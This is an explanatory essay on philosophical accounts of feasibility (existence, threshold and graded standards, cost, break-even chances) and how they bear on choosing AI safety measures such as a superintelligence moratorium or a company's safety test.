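# Feasibility as a probability of success in choosing AI safety measures

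## What does it mean to call an AI safety measure feasible?

AI safety measures are actions, policies, rules and technical safeguards proposed to reduce risks from artificial intelligence. Most of the debate concerns misuse, accidents and the loss of human control over very capable systems, but some philosophers also worry that AI systems might one day suffer. Proponents of a measure usually say that it should be feasible, and opponents often reply that it is not. Political philosophers have studied what feasibility means for more than twenty years, mostly for aims such as ending global poverty or abolishing nuclear weapons, and much of their work also applies to AI.

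AI safety measures vary greatly in size. A large one is a global moratorium, an agreement among governments to halt the development of the most advanced AI for a period. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, called for a prohibition on superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually every economically relevant field. The prohibition would last until scientists broadly agreed that development could proceed safely and the public strongly supported it. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) records the common doubts that each state has an incentive to defect, even if all would gain from stopping together, and that states lack ways to verify that the others have stopped. A much smaller measure is a new test that one AI company runs on its own models before it releases them. A manager can order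 the test and a small team can write it, without any treaty.

Three people may agree on every fact about AI and world politics but answer differently when asked whether the moratorium is feasible, because they use three different standards. One says yes, because no law of nature prevents governments from signing a treaty and keeping it. Another says no, because the attempt would very probably fail. The third says only that the company's test is more feasible than the moratorium.

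- Under the **existence standard**, a measure is feasible if some available action has a chance above zero of bringing it about. Lawford-Smith (2012), in *Understanding Political Feasibility*, gives this definition in order to argue that it is too weak to do much work in politics.
- Under the **threshold standard**, a measure is feasible only if the chance of success, given an attempt, is high enough. Brennan and Southwood (2007), in *Feasibility in Action and Attitude*, require a "reasonable probability of success conditional upon trying".
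- Under the **graded standard**, feasibility comes in degrees and rises with the chance of success, so that people can rank measures by it. Philosophers call this scalar feasibility, and Lawford-Smith prefers it.

A case from Stemplowska (2016), in *Feasibility*, shows how much the standards can differ. Someone has a heart attack in the house of a person with no medical training. That person might, with extraordinary luck, open the patient's chest and repair the heart. The operation is feasible by the existence standard, infeasible by any sensible threshold, and near the bottom of a graded scale.

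The standard a speaker has in mind often depends on the speaker's purpose. In *A Multifunctional Account of Political Feasibility*, Carey (2025) observes that people call proposals feasible or infeasible to separate the possible from the impossible, to choose among options, to predict, and to settle whether someone deserves blame for a failure. Carey argues against philosophers who reduce these uses to one. Nicholas Southwood, for example, holds that to call a proposal feasible is to judge it worth deliberating about. Carey accepts that people use the word this way, but points out that they still compare the options' chances after deciding which ones are worth deliberating about. So a campaigner who blames a government for refusing to negotiate a moratorium need not be contradicting a funder who doubts that money spent on the campaign would achieve anything.

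### Conditional probability and expected value

Two pieces of elementary probability run through the whole subject. The first is conditional probability, the probability of one thing on the assumption that another holds. Brennan and Southwood describe a father so lazy that he will almost certainly stay in bed with the newspaper on Saturday morning and miss his daughter's hockey game. Nothing stops him from going. To put invented numbers on the case, suppose that he makes the effort one Saturday in twenty, and that when he does, he reaches the game 95% of the time. Then:

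- P(attends | tries) = 0.95, where the upright bar means "given that";
- P(attends) = 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475, or a little under 5%.

Brennan and Southwood think it would be a mistake to say that going to the game is infeasible for the father just because he doesn't want to go, so they measure the chance of success given an attempt. By that measure, a safety test is also feasible for a company that could easily run it but doesn't want to.

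Expected value is the sum of the values of all possible results, each multiplied by its probability. In *How to deal with risks of AI suffering*, the philosopher Dung (2023) supposes that someone is 50% confident that an AI system is sentient, meaning it can have experiences that feel good or bad. If a treatment would cause 100 units of suffering to a sentient system and none to a non-sentient one, the expected suffering is 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 0 = 50 units. The harm therefore counts half as much as the same harm to a being whose sentience nobody doubts.

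The calculation likewise discounts the good a measure would do by its chance of success, so a more feasible measure is not necessarily a better one. Lawford-Smith treats feasibility as one consideration alongside how desirable an outcome is and how risky it would be to pursue.

### Four desiderata for dealing with AI suffering

Dung's paper explicitly requires responses to an AI risk to be feasible. The risk is that people will create artificial systems that can suffer. Developers could copy such systems cheaply, perhaps by the trillion, and might fail to recognise the suffering at all. Dung considers the probability uncertain but too large to neglect, and sets out four desiderata (features that a good approach to the problem should have).

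*Beneficence* means that the approach reduces the risk of machine suffering as much as possible. It should do this without making other very bad outcomes more likely and, as far as possible, without sacrificing very good ones, such as the growth and scientific progress that AI may bring. Dung's example of a failure is the policy of treating every doubtful system as incapable of suffering unless strong evidence shows otherwise. If such a system can suffer and people copy it in vast numbers, the policy does far more harm than too much caution would have done.

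*Action-guidance* means that the approach is concrete enough for people to act on. An agnostic who leaves the question of sentience to future science gives no such guidance. Somebody has to decide now whether a company may deploy a system that some people believe is sentient, and waiting means, in practice, treating the system as if it were not sentient.

*Consistency with our epistemic situation* means that the approach works with what people know and can soon expect to learn. A plan to identify every AI system that can suffer, and no others, does not meet this condition. Researchers disagree about which theory of consciousness is correct, the theories are too vague to give definite verdicts about machines, and nobody has a reliable behavioural sign of sentience in an AI.

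*Feasibility* means that some relevant agent can carry out the approach in practice. The agent may be an individual, a research group, a company or a government. Dung defines feasibility as a probability and treats it as a matter of degree.

Feasibility is worth listing separately because a plan can do well on other criteria and still have little chance of being carried out. Dung's best example is a proposal by Bradford Saad and Adam Bradley. They want developers to give machine learning lower priority and to pursue whole brain emulation, which means scanning a human brain and running a functional copy of it as software. Because the copy would match a human brain function by function, observers could work out which of its states amount to suffering. Dung grants that this respects the limits of present knowledge, and agrees that emulation would be a better route to sentient AI than machine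 learning, other things being equal. The proposal is also fairly specific. But virtually all commercially relevant AI research has nothing to do with brain emulation, and Dung judges the switch only slightly more feasible than stopping AI progress in general, which he assumes to be infeasible at present.

Dung treats feasibility as separate from beneficence. On the approach he favours, people rank possible actions by how much expected suffering each would prevent, and if the top action is too infeasible, they move down to the next one they can realistically pursue. Beneficence then describes the good that would follow if people acted, while feasibility describes the prospect of getting them to act. If "benefit" already included the chance that anyone acts on a plan, a plan nobody will follow would have an expected benefit close to zero, and a further mark against it for infeasibility would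 count the same defect twice. Keeping the two apart also leaves a record of what the best measure would have been, which matters if circumstances change.

### A reasonable expectation of success

Fernandez, Kyosovska and colleagues (2024), in *AI Consciousness and Public Perceptions*, adopt Dung's four desiderata as criteria for choosing among interventions. They apply them to a wider set of dangers, including human disempowerment and geopolitical instability as well as AI suffering. Their feasibility criterion requires more than practical possibility. An intervention should be "realistic to implement", and "there should also be a reasonable expectation of success" for the relevant actor, such as an AI lab or a government agency.

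Practical possibility is close to the existence standard, and the "reasonable expectation" is a threshold, though Fernandez and colleagues do not say how high. A page later they treat feasibility as a matter of degree, recommending a moratorium only on research that aims at conscious AI, partly because the narrower scope makes it more feasible than a ban on all AI research. All three standards therefore appear within a few pages under the word "feasible." This is fine as long as readers notice which standard is being used, since a measure may well be more feasible than a global ban and still fall short of a reasonable expectation of success.

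The bigger gap is that the definition doesn't say what counts as success. In a footnote, Fernandez and colleagues include both the probability that other necessary actors can be convinced to enact the intervention and the probability that it achieves positive results once enacted. They cite Dung for this, but Dung's own definition covers only whether the approach gets implemented. He treats whether it then does any good as a matter of beneficence. Under the wider definition, a test that detects nothing would therefore score lower on both feasibility and beneficence.

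### Adopted, carried out, effective

Proposals for AI safety measures tend to run together three kinds of success:

1. **Adoption**: those with the authority to do so decide to use the measure.
2. **Carrying out**: people do what the decision requires, properly and for as long as it requires.
3. **Risk reduction**: the harm becomes less likely, or less severe, than it would otherwise have been.

Suppose the company's new test looks for signs of consciousness. It could be of little use even if management approved it quickly and engineers ran it faithfully on every model. Dung warns that developers can build a system that shows a sign of consciousness without the deeper features the sign is supposed to indicate, and Fernandez and colleagues add that progress in AI may make particular tests obsolete.

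The moratorium faces obstacles at every stage, from adoption through implementation to risk reduction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a halt and acknowledges these obstacles. As of mid-2025, the United States and China were not worried enough about superintelligence to adopt such an agreement. If countries did sign one, secret facilities might undermine its implementation. Researchers might also find a way to build dangerous systems with far less computing hardware, in which case the agreement's hardware limits would no longer reduce the risk, even if every signatory complied.

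Health researchers made these distinctions some time ago because they often had to explain why programmes that worked in trials failed elsewhere. *Adoption, reach, and implementation of a cancer education intervention*, on a programme in African American churches, separates intervention failure, where the programme does not work in its new setting, from implementation failure, where a good programme is "deployed incorrectly or weakly". Intervention failure calls for a different programme, while implementation failure calls for better delivery of the same one. *Six practical recommendations for improved implementation outcomes reporting* discusses a standard list of eight outcomes that includes adoption, feasibility and fidelity as separate items. Fidelity is roughly how closely staff follow the programme's design. Feasibility has a narrow meaning in this field. *Implementation of a parent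 training intervention (SPARCK)*, a protocol for a trial in Norway, defines it as how far the people involved believe that they can successfully use or carry out an intervention in a given setting. This definition does not cover whether children's mental health then improves.

Writers on AI governance have no such settled usage. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates the feasibility of ways for states to check one another's compliance, assuming political will comparable to the American response to the attacks of 11 September 2001. "High" feasibility means no known major technological hurdle, and "medium" means that fewer than 200 experts could probably supply the missing innovation within a year. Both ratings assume that a mechanism has been adopted and measure how hard it would be to carry out. But "low" covers mechanisms that are politically intractable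 as well as those that are technically very hard, so a low rating alone doesn't show which obstacle is meant. The report describes its assumptions as very optimistic and expresses low confidence in most of the estimates. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) puts effectiveness and feasibility into a single category. It uses "effectiveness" for how ready a policy is in design and implementation before anyone has observed an outcome, although most readers would take an effective policy to be one that had worked.

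*GPS-Bench* (Le, Bui and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for computer simulations of policy, scores predictions of whether a measure will pass separately from predictions of whom it will affect and whether it will help or harm them. Its running example is the export controls on advanced chips that the United States issued in October 2022. Adoption was complete on the day the controls were issued. Afterwards, chipmakers lobbied to change the thresholds, foundries and allied countries replanned their supply, and China responded with controls of its own.

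The three kinds of success form a chain of conditional probabilities. If a measure can reduce the risk only once people have adopted it and carried it out, then

P(risk reduced by the measure) = P(adopted) × P(carried out | adopted) × P(risk reduced | carried out).

How two measures compare depends on which link in the chain is being judged, as an example with invented figures shows. The company's test has a 90% chance of being adopted, a 90% chance of then being carried out, and a 10% chance of then reducing the risk, so its overall chance of success is 8.1%. The moratorium's chances at the same three links are 5%, 50% and 80%, so its overall chance is 2%. If "feasible" means likely to be adopted, the test is eighteen times as feasible as the moratorium. Over the whole chain, the test is only about four times as likely to succeed. On the last link alone, the moratorium ranks first, with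 an 80% chance of reducing the risk if carried out, compared with 10% for the test.

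## Is a possible path enough, or must success be likely?

With the invented figures above, the moratorium has a 2% chance of reducing the risk and the company's test has an 8.1% chance. Both measures are feasible by the existence standard, as is any measure with a one-in-a-billion chance of success, but neither is feasible if the threshold is 50%. Philosophers have defended both standards, and each leads to some conclusions that are hard to accept.

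### Any chance above zero

Lawford-Smith builds up the existence standard in steps, starting with the commonsense idea that an outcome is feasible if it is possible to bring it about. She then asks who has to be able to do it. In her example, the grapes in a vineyard will go bad unless somebody picks them soon. No individual could pick them all in time, but a fruit-pickers' union could, so the agents who matter must include groups as well as individuals. She counts a group as an agent only if it has some procedure for making decisions and coordinating its members. A neighbourhood where one person wants to pick and all the others refuse doesn't count, because it has no way of acting together. A government has such a procedure, but humanity as a whole, which campaigners sometimes urge to stop building dangerous AI, does not.

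For Lawford-Smith, an agent can bring about an outcome if at least one of the agent's available actions has a probability above zero of producing it. The harvest is still feasible if the nearest union is several countries away and would have to fly in at great expense, though it may not be worth the fare. Because some actions only become available later, Lawford-Smith adds a period within which the action must become available. For example, citizens who haven't registered can't vote today, but they can fill in a form today and vote next month.

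She writes the result as a formula:

BF(O) if and only if there is an action A such that P(O | A) > 0

BF(O) means that the outcome O is feasible in the binary, yes-or-no sense. Some agent must have the action A as an option during the relevant period. P(O | A) is the probability of O given that the agent takes A.

Only a hard constraint can reduce that probability to zero. Some hard constraints, such as the rules of logic and the laws of nature, apply to everyone at all times. For example, if a political theory promises every citizen more than the average national income, the promise is logically impossible to keep. Other hard constraints are temporary. A construction project can't use more money or labor than its builders could obtain by any means. Hard constraints can also apply to particular agents. A person who speaks only one language can't give a speech in another this afternoon, although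 lessons might change that by next year. An AI laboratory faces a temporary hard constraint if it has no way of obtaining enough computing power before a deadline.

Distrust between the United States and China, by contrast, makes a moratorium less likely but not impossible, so Lawford-Smith would class it as a soft constraint, along with economic systems, political institutions and culture. Soft constraints do not affect the answer under this formula.

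She also requires the outcome to be reasonably stable. She thinks that people who ask whether an arrangement is feasible usually have some length of time in mind. A halt to AI development that collapsed within a week would not be what anyone had proposed. Wiens, in *Political Ideals and the Feasibility Frontier*, disagrees. He says it is feasible to balance a spinning top on its point, even though a nudge will knock it over. He would treat stability as part of what makes an outcome desirable. Supporters of a moratorium can easily avoid this dispute by stating how long the halt is supposed to last.

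Lawford-Smith favors such a weak test because of the principle that "ought implies can", meaning that nobody has a duty to do what they cannot do. If infeasibility cancels a duty, a strict test of feasibility will cancel many duties, including some that people could have fulfilled. She doesn't want to exclude very good outcomes unless it is fairly certain that nobody can achieve them. Her paper opens with the end of slavery and the winning of equal rights for women, both of which might well have failed a strict test at the time.

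In discussing the vineyard, Lawford-Smith mentions the case where only one person is available to pick the grapes. Someone who rounds very remote possibilities down to zero will call the harvest infeasible, while someone who reserves zero for outcomes that are certain not to happen will give the lone picker a tiny chance and call the harvest feasible. Political forecasts almost never justify that certainty, so by the second standard nearly every political proposal is feasible.

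### Lotteries and lucky throws

The main complaint against the existence standard is that it counts too many plans as feasible. Southwood points out in *The feasibility issue* that no law of logic or nature prevents him from single-handedly solving the Israel-Palestine conflict, or from persuading Donald Trump to adopt Swedish parental leave. Williams, in *What do you mean by 'infeasible?'*, imagines a country with a collapsing economy whose government opens mines in the hope of striking gold. That could work, and so could a company's plan to stop testing its AI models and hope that they all turn out to be harmless. If all of these plans are feasible, knowing that a plan is feasible does little to help anyone choose among plans.

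Wiens proposes a narrower yes-or-no test that takes practical conditions into account. He notes that officials who call something infeasible rarely mean that the laws of nature rule it out. When President Goodluck Jonathan of Nigeria said that 2017 was not a feasible start date for a free trade regime covering Africa, he meant that conditions on the continent would not allow it to run smoothly.

Wiens models feasibility on the production possibility frontier, which economists use to describe the most an economy can produce with its labour, capital and materials. He widens the inputs to include technology, institutions and people's capacity to be motivated, and calls them all-purpose resources. An outcome is feasible only if people can reach it from the resources they have now. They may convert one resource into another along the way, or invest some to have more later. For example, a group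 of governments with money but no inspectors could spend some of the money on training inspectors to police a treaty.

It must also be possible to supply all the resources at once. Wiens imagines a goal that requires 12 units of institutional capacity, 20 units of motivation, 5 units of technology and $15 million. A country might be able to supply any one of these but not all four, because whatever it uses for one is no longer available for the others. Supporters of a moratorium could face the same difficulty. States could perhaps build good technology for verifying compliance in ten years, and a frightening accident might give them the will to sign a treaty within months, but they might not have the technology and the will at the same time.

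This is an improvement, but Wiens says he has given only a necessary condition for feasibility. Southwood shows why it isn't sufficient with the example of winning ten different lotteries in a single day. The only resource this takes is the price of ten tickets, which most people can afford, but if each ticket has one chance in a million, the chance of ten wins is one in 10^60. Wiens can't object that the odds are too low, because he deliberately excludes probability from feasibility. He thinks it matters when people choose a policy, but not when they work out which outcomes are feasible.

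Southwood and Wiens argue in *"Actual" Does Not Imply "Feasible"* that an outcome isn't feasible if it would be a fluke, meaning that it occurs in too small a proportion of the ways things could go, given the circumstances. They describe a mining company that needs US$10 billion by early next week to avoid bankruptcy. Its directors have tried everything else, and the chief executive suggests buying a lottery ticket. Even if the ticket won and the company avoided bankruptcy, avoiding it would not have been feasible beforehand.

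This conclusion conflicts with a popular argument about ambitious reforms, which says that people once thought abolishing slavery was infeasible, yet it happened, so reforms that look infeasible today may be feasible too. Lawford-Smith accepts at least part of this argument. She says we know emancipation was feasible because it took place, which follows from her formula, since whatever happens had some chance of happening. Southwood and Wiens reply that an event can take place without having been feasible. They argue that the fact that abolition happened doesn't prove it wasn't a fluke, though they don't claim it was one. Anyone who cites an old arms treaty as proof that an AI treaty is feasible has the same problem. They would also need to show that, given the position the states were in, signing the old treaty was not a lucky accident.

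Philosophers had already argued about ability in much the same way. In the 1970s Anthony Kenny used the example of a hopeless darts player who happens to hit the bullseye. The throw doesn't show that he has the ability to hit it, because he can't do it again when he wants to. Southwood and Wiens mention a similar case from David Estlund, who says he might draw the jack of hearts from a shuffled pack but has no ability to do so. On the other side, J. L. Austin described a golfer who sinks a difficult putt, and thought that in ordinary English, sinking it is enough to show that he was able to.

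Both ways of talking are good English, which is one reason Southwood and Wiens don't rest their case on usage. But Austin was talking about a putt that had already gone in. A planner has to decide before the putt whether to count on it, and Kenny's sense of ability is the useful one for that decision.

### A reasonable chance, given an attempt

The threshold that Brennan and Southwood proposed in 2007 rules out all of these cases. Ten lottery wins, a bullseye from a hopeless player and an economy saved by random gold mines have no "reasonable probability of success conditional upon trying", and this is clear without a list of resources.

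Brennan and Southwood wanted the definition for their version of "ought implies can", which holds that a person ought to do something only if it is feasible for that person to do it. They point out that this principle affects which other duties people have. Suppose someone carelessly misses a plane to a friend's wedding in New Zealand, and no other flight will arrive in time. Going to the wedding is now infeasible, so perhaps the person ought to call and apologise instead. Under the existence standard, attending would still be feasible, because there is always a minute chance that a stranger with a private jet will offer a lift. The traveller therefore could not use the principle to conclude that the duty to attend had lapsed.

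The threshold also works well on clear political cases. Southwood says the Australian government could feasibly process and resettle refugees in Australia instead of offshore, even if it has little desire to, because it would succeed if it tried. It can't feasibly eradicate recreational drugs, because it has no reasonable prospect of success no matter how it tries.

Brennan and Southwood don't say what probability of success counts as reasonable. As far as they can tell, their definition gives the right answer in most of the difficult cases, but they allow that "feasible" may have no informative definition. Any sensible threshold would exclude ten lottery wins, but the exact number matters a lot for measures with a 2%, 8% or 30% chance of success. A proposal for a new treaty or a new kind of safety test could easily fall in that range.

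### A jump from the fifth floor

In *The reasonability threshold in feasibility as 'conditional probability'*, Chahboun finds a dilemma in the obvious way to set the required probability of success, which is to look at what is at stake. Suppose a person on the fifth floor of a building has a one-in-ten chance of surviving a jump from the window. If a fire is raging and there is no other way out, jumping seems reasonable. If there is no fire and the person only wants to skip the stairs to catch the last bus home, the same chance is far too low.

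If the threshold stays where people would put it when there is no fire, then surviving the jump is infeasible even during the fire, and it seems that people should sometimes do what is infeasible for them. If the threshold falls when the alternatives get worse, then feasibility depends on the alternatives. Surviving the jump would become feasible when the staircase caught fire and infeasible again when the fire brigade put it out, although the fall itself had not changed.

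According to Chahboun, this problem has led some philosophers to give up the threshold. She says that Southwood now understands feasibility in another way, and she cites Gilabert and Lawford-Smith for the view that feasibility is a matter of degree or comparison. The abstract of their *Political Feasibility*, however, describes two tests, one categorical and one comparative. Chahboun wants to keep the threshold. In her abstract, she says that feasibility can't do its job in political theory without one, and that a reasonable probability of success is the most plausible candidate. She also promises different ways to escape the dilemma but doesn't explain them there.

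She also denies that a threshold makes feasibility "moralized", that is, makes value judgments part of the concept. She needs to deny this because if "reasonable" means "reasonable given how good or bad the alternatives are", two people who disagree about the alternatives will disagree about what is feasible, even if they agree on all the odds. Wiens gives a good reason for keeping the two kinds of judgment separate. Suppose a society could become more equal, but only by authoritarian means. He would call greater equality feasible but, because of the means, less desirable. Readers can then see whether an argument depends on feasibility or desirability.

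Separating the jump from the survival resolves the dilemma fairly simply. The person in the burning building would almost always succeed in climbing onto the sill and letting go, so jumping is feasible with or without a fire, and a neighbour who shouts "jump!" isn't asking for anything infeasible. Surviving is too unlikely to meet any ordinary threshold for feasibility in either case, but nobody tells the person that they have a duty to survive. The fire makes the jump worth trying but doesn't change its feasibility. Similarly, the mining company's directors can feasibly buy a ticket but can't feasibly save the company by buying one.

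A government considering a moratorium can open negotiations, offer inspections and publish a draft treaty. It would very probably manage all three if it tried, even if a lasting halt remained very unlikely. So a government may still have a duty to negotiate even if a lasting halt is infeasible. Defenders of negotiations must give separate reasons for holding them, but don't have to show that they will probably lead to a lasting halt.

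Supporters of the threshold may dislike this solution because it makes the threshold less useful. Almost any plan that is unlikely to succeed includes a first step that somebody can feasibly take. People who agree that the step is feasible still have to decide whether it is worth taking, and the threshold doesn't help them decide.

### Feasible at what cost?

Some philosophers include cost in the definition of feasibility. Southwood lists Juha Räikkä, Allen Buchanan and David Miller among those who hold versions of the view that an outcome is feasible if the agent can achieve it without undue cost. Räikkä and Buchanan mean costs that are in fact disproportionate, whatever the agent thinks of them. For Miller, a cost is undue if it forces agents to act against their fundamental values and convictions.

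Definitions of this kind can account for Chahboun's two jumps, because a nine-in-ten chance of death is an undue cost for catching a bus but an acceptable one for escaping a fire. They also fit the way many people talk. A manager who says that another six months of safety testing "isn't feasible" may well mean that the delay would be too expensive, not that the engineers would fail to finish the tests.

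Southwood has several objections to this definition. It always makes sense to say "I agree that this would be extremely costly, but is it infeasible?", which would be an odd question if "extremely costly" and "infeasible" meant the same thing. People also sometimes have to consider a terribly costly option because all the others are worse. Finally, the definition uses the word "achieve", and it is circular if an outcome that an agent can achieve is just a feasible outcome. If it is instead an outcome that is possible, or likely, given an attempt, then the account is one of the others with a condition about cost added.

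Southwood reports work with Matthew Lindauer in which ordinary speakers resisted calling seriously costly things feasible, but the resistance could disappear once someone made the costs explicit. This suggests that people often say "infeasible" as shorthand for "too costly", and stop when they can mention the cost directly.

Lawford-Smith adds that the effort an action takes doesn't determine how likely it is to succeed. A man named Brett could put all his time and resources into performing his wife's favourite opera in a desperate attempt to save their marriage. That enormous effort alone doesn't make the performance any less feasible. Betting everything on black at a casino takes almost no effort, but it doubles the gambler's money slightly less than half the time.

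These objections justify keeping a measure's drawbacks out of the definition of feasibility, and doing so makes arguments about AI easier to follow. Someone who calls a moratorium infeasible may mean that states would fail to maintain it, or that the world would lose too much by going without more capable AI. Evidence that cheating is hard to detect supports the first claim but is irrelevant to the second.

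### The break-even chance

Cost still has to come in somewhere. The simplest way is to weigh it against the chance of success afterwards, with an expected value calculation. Suppose that an attempt costs c whether or not it succeeds, that success is worth v, and that failure is worth nothing. If the chance of success is p, then the expected value of the attempt is

p × v − c

This is above zero when p × v is greater than c. Dividing both sides by v gives the condition for a worthwhile attempt:

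p > c/v

The fraction c/v is the break-even chance. An attempt that costs 10 has a break-even chance of 1% if success is worth 1,000 and 50% if success is worth 20. With the invented chances from earlier, spending 10 on the moratorium makes sense if success is worth more than 500 (10 divided by 0.02). Spending 10 on the company's test makes sense if success is worth more than about 123.

Lawford-Smith reaches the same view without algebra. She says an unlikely outcome can be worth pursuing because it would be so good, while an outcome that would make little difference may not be worth pursuing unless it is likely.

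The formula is easy to adjust for attempts that do damage when they fail. A failed moratorium might do some if the most careful developers stopped work while others carried on in secret. If a failure causes additional harm d, the attempt is worthwhile when p × v is greater than c + (1 − p) × d, or in other words when

p > (c + d)/(v + d)

With a cost of 10, a value of 1,000 and a harm of 100, the break-even chance rises from 1% to 10%.

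Both versions compare the attempt with doing nothing, which they assume is worth zero. But on the ordinary evening, the alternative for Chahboun's jumper is to walk down the stairs and live. If catching the bus is worth one ten-thousandth as much as staying alive, jumping is the better choice only when the chance of surviving it is above 1/1.0001, or about 99.99%. In the fire, the alternative is death, so any chance above zero is enough. The jumper's actual chance is 10% both times, but the fire lowers the chance needed to make jumping the better choice.

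### What a threshold adds to cost and benefit

Anyone who knows p, c and v doesn't need a threshold to decide whether an attempt is worthwhile, and a fixed threshold can lead to the wrong decision. Suppose a funder rejects everything with a chance below 10%, and every attempt costs 10. The funder would reject a measure with a 5% chance of producing 1,000 units of value, although its expected value is 50 − 10 = 40. A measure with a 40% chance of producing 20 units would pass the threshold with an expected value of 8 − 10 = −2. Setting the threshold at each measure's break-even chance would prevent these mistakes, but then "feasible" would only mean "worth attempting".

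The best reply is that a threshold serves a different purpose. In *Feasibility as deliberation-worthiness*, Southwood distinguishes considerations that make an option worth deliberating about from considerations that help people choose among such options. He imagines recovering from a surfing accident and wondering whether to surf again. He has a reason to surf because he enjoys it and a reason not to because it is dangerous. The feasibility of surfing gives him no reason either way, and means only that he has a decision to make.

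In Southwood's view, an option is available to an agent if the agent's decision could settle whether it happens. Nobody can sensibly decide to hit the bullseye a hundred times in a row blindfolded. If someone did it by a miracle, the decision would not have determined the result in the relevant sense, because the same decision would have led to failure in nearly all other cases. An option's drawbacks don't affect whether it is available. It may be wrong for a government even to consider building a utopia that requires massive human rights violations, but the violations don't put the project outside the government's power.

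One advantage of this approach is that people who disagree about values can still use it. Southwood says that a progressive and a conservative who will never agree on immigration can still agree that a certain immigration policy is feasible. Similarly, one person may think that halting the development of superintelligence would prevent a catastrophe, while another thinks it would deprive the world of decades of medical progress. They can't agree on v, or even on whether it is positive, so they can't get a common answer from the break-even formula. But they may still agree about whether states could enforce a halt.

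Lawford-Smith offers a more modest reason to think about feasibility separately. Calculating every cost, risk and benefit takes time and energy that people often don't have, and a rough sense of what is feasible and what is desirable may be good enough. She accepts that this shortcut will sometimes give the wrong answer, because it leaves out the risks.

But a screening rule has a danger that a calculation does not, because when people wrongly judge something infeasible, Southwood notes, they stop deliberating about it, so nobody is likely to discover the mistake. This is close to Lawford-Smith's original reason for keeping the binary test weak. Southwood doesn't give a number either. He requires the decision to lead to success in a "sufficiently high proportion" of cases. He no longer accepts the definition he gave with Brennan, partly because some people can't bring themselves to try.

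A threshold is most useful when someone has to rely on an outcome. If a government left its AI companies unregulated because it expected a treaty to halt development, the treaty would need to be likely. If it were only deciding whether to send negotiators, a chance above the break-even point would be enough.

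## How can degrees of feasibility be measured and used?

A government deciding whether to send negotiators needs to know roughly how good its chances are, and a bare yes or no hides that. The graded standard keeps the information. Gilabert and Lawford-Smith use it alongside a yes-or-no standard, in a pair of tests that Hamlin (2017), in *Feasibility Four Ways*, quotes in full. In plainer words they are:

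- Binary test: an agent can feasibly bring about an outcome by some action only if no hard constraint rules this out in the circumstances.
- Scalar test: it is more feasible for agent X to bring about outcome O₁ than for agent Y to bring about O₂ if, given the soft constraints, X would be more likely to succeed by trying.

In symbols, the scalar comparison is P(O₁ | X tries) > P(O₂ | Y tries). People can often make it without numbers. Someone may be sure that one company could more easily run a new safety test than fifty governments could enforce a moratorium, without being able to put a percentage on either. But the ranking alone doesn't show whether the test is twice as likely to succeed as the moratorium or two hundred times as likely, which matters if the moratorium would do far more good.

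### The chance given the best action

Lawford-Smith gives a formula that yields a number:

SF(O) = P(O | maxA)

SF(O) is the scalar feasibility of the outcome O, and maxA is whichever available action gives O its best chance. The binary formula only required that some action give O a chance above zero. The scalar formula uses the best action because almost any outcome is unlikely if people go about it badly. Breaking a window, for example, is feasible because throwing a brick at it will very probably work, even though staring at it almost certainly won't.

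Suppose a regulator wants every large AI company in a country to run the same safety test within two years. Suppose also that a public letter has a 5% chance of achieving this, a voluntary code 30% and a legal requirement 70%. The feasibility of the outcome is then 70%, the highest of the three. If parliament took away the regulator's power to make binding rules, the feasibility would drop to 30%.

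The formula also distinguishes the two vineyard cases that were hard to classify with the binary test. A fruit-pickers' union might have a 95% chance of getting all the grapes in, and a lone picker a one-in-a-million chance. With the formula, nobody has to decide whether to round the lone picker's chance down to zero.

"Best" here means only most likely to produce the outcome. If the regulator could raise the chance of the outcome from 70% to 75% by threatening to jail executives over paperwork errors, its feasibility would be 75%, even though no sensible regulator would make that threat. People who propose a measure usually have a particular method in mind, and they should use that method's chance of success, so supporters of the voluntary code can't claim 70%.

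The formula works less well for actions that nobody knows how to identify. A burglar with one guess at a safe's four-digit code has a 1 in 10,000 chance of opening it. Yet the best available action seems to give a 100% chance, because the right code is certain to open the safe and no hard constraint stops the burglar from typing it. Similarly, there may be a program that would keep a very powerful AI system under control, and a programmer could physically type it today, but nobody knows what to type.

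In *The Two-Dimensional Analysis of Feasibility*, Silva (2019) suggests a solution while defending the two tests against Stemplowska's case of the untrained heart surgeon. Silva says the tests concern intentional action. They often rely on what the philosopher Randolph Clarke calls wide ability: having the necessary skill or know-how, being mentally and physically able to use it, and having the opportunity. The burglar lacks the know-how to type the right code and so can only guess.

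Silva uses this mainly to argue that the amateur's operation is infeasible in the binary sense, but accepts in a footnote that a 0.001% chance would still be above zero, which makes feasibility a matter of degree. The footnote fits Lawford-Smith's formula better than the binary claim does. If the only action that counts is an attempt the amateur could knowingly make, the chance is tiny, and calling it zero would make little practical difference.

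### Soft constraints

Because of soft constraints, the regulator's best action has a 70% chance of success instead of 100%. Lawford-Smith lists these constraints as the economic system, political institutions, culture (including religion and a society's accepted morality), and other people's motives and psychology. For example, socialists can win support for reforms in a capitalist country, but the existing economy and people's attachment to it make success less likely.

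A moratorium on advanced AI would face economic, institutional and cultural soft constraints. Investors have paid for data centres and expect new models in return. For the United States to join a formal treaty, two-thirds of the senators present must vote for it. Researchers used to publishing openly may resist secrecy rules.

Hamlin describes electoral commitments as an institutional constraint. Politicians commit themselves to policies to win elections, and the fear of breaking those commitments usually keeps them honest, but it occasionally locks opposing parties into positions that leave no room for compromise. A government that had promised voters to win a race for the most capable AI would find it hard to sign an agreement to halt development, even if its ministers had privately changed their minds.

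None of this shows how to turn a list of constraints into a number. Lawford-Smith assumes that her three main kinds of constraint have equal priority but mentions that they may differ in strength. Counting constraints is therefore not enough, because four weak ones may lower the probability of success less than a single strong one.

Wiens doubts that hard and soft constraints are distinct, since there are hard limits on how much money, institutional capacity and motivation people can obtain. Silva replies that the world can contain both. The United States has the resources for a fairer and more efficient healthcare system, and Britain and Switzerland run better and cheaper ones on quite different models. Silva thinks political culture and vested interests prevent reform, and that persuasion and bargaining could overcome them. Silva is right that one resource can involve both kinds of constraint.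 An AI laboratory can't buy more chips this year than the factories will make, which is a hard constraint, but a finance director's reluctance to pay for safety tests is a soft one.

Soft constraints can also weaken over time. Silva cites surveys in which support for same-sex marriage in the United States rose from 12.6% in 1988 to 54.9% in 2014, a year before the Supreme Court legalised it nationwide. Many people changed their minds, and younger, more tolerant generations replaced older ones. Silva concludes that legalisation had low feasibility in the 1980s and high feasibility in the 2010s. Wiens would object that an outcome is already feasible if people can reach it later by a long and complicated route.

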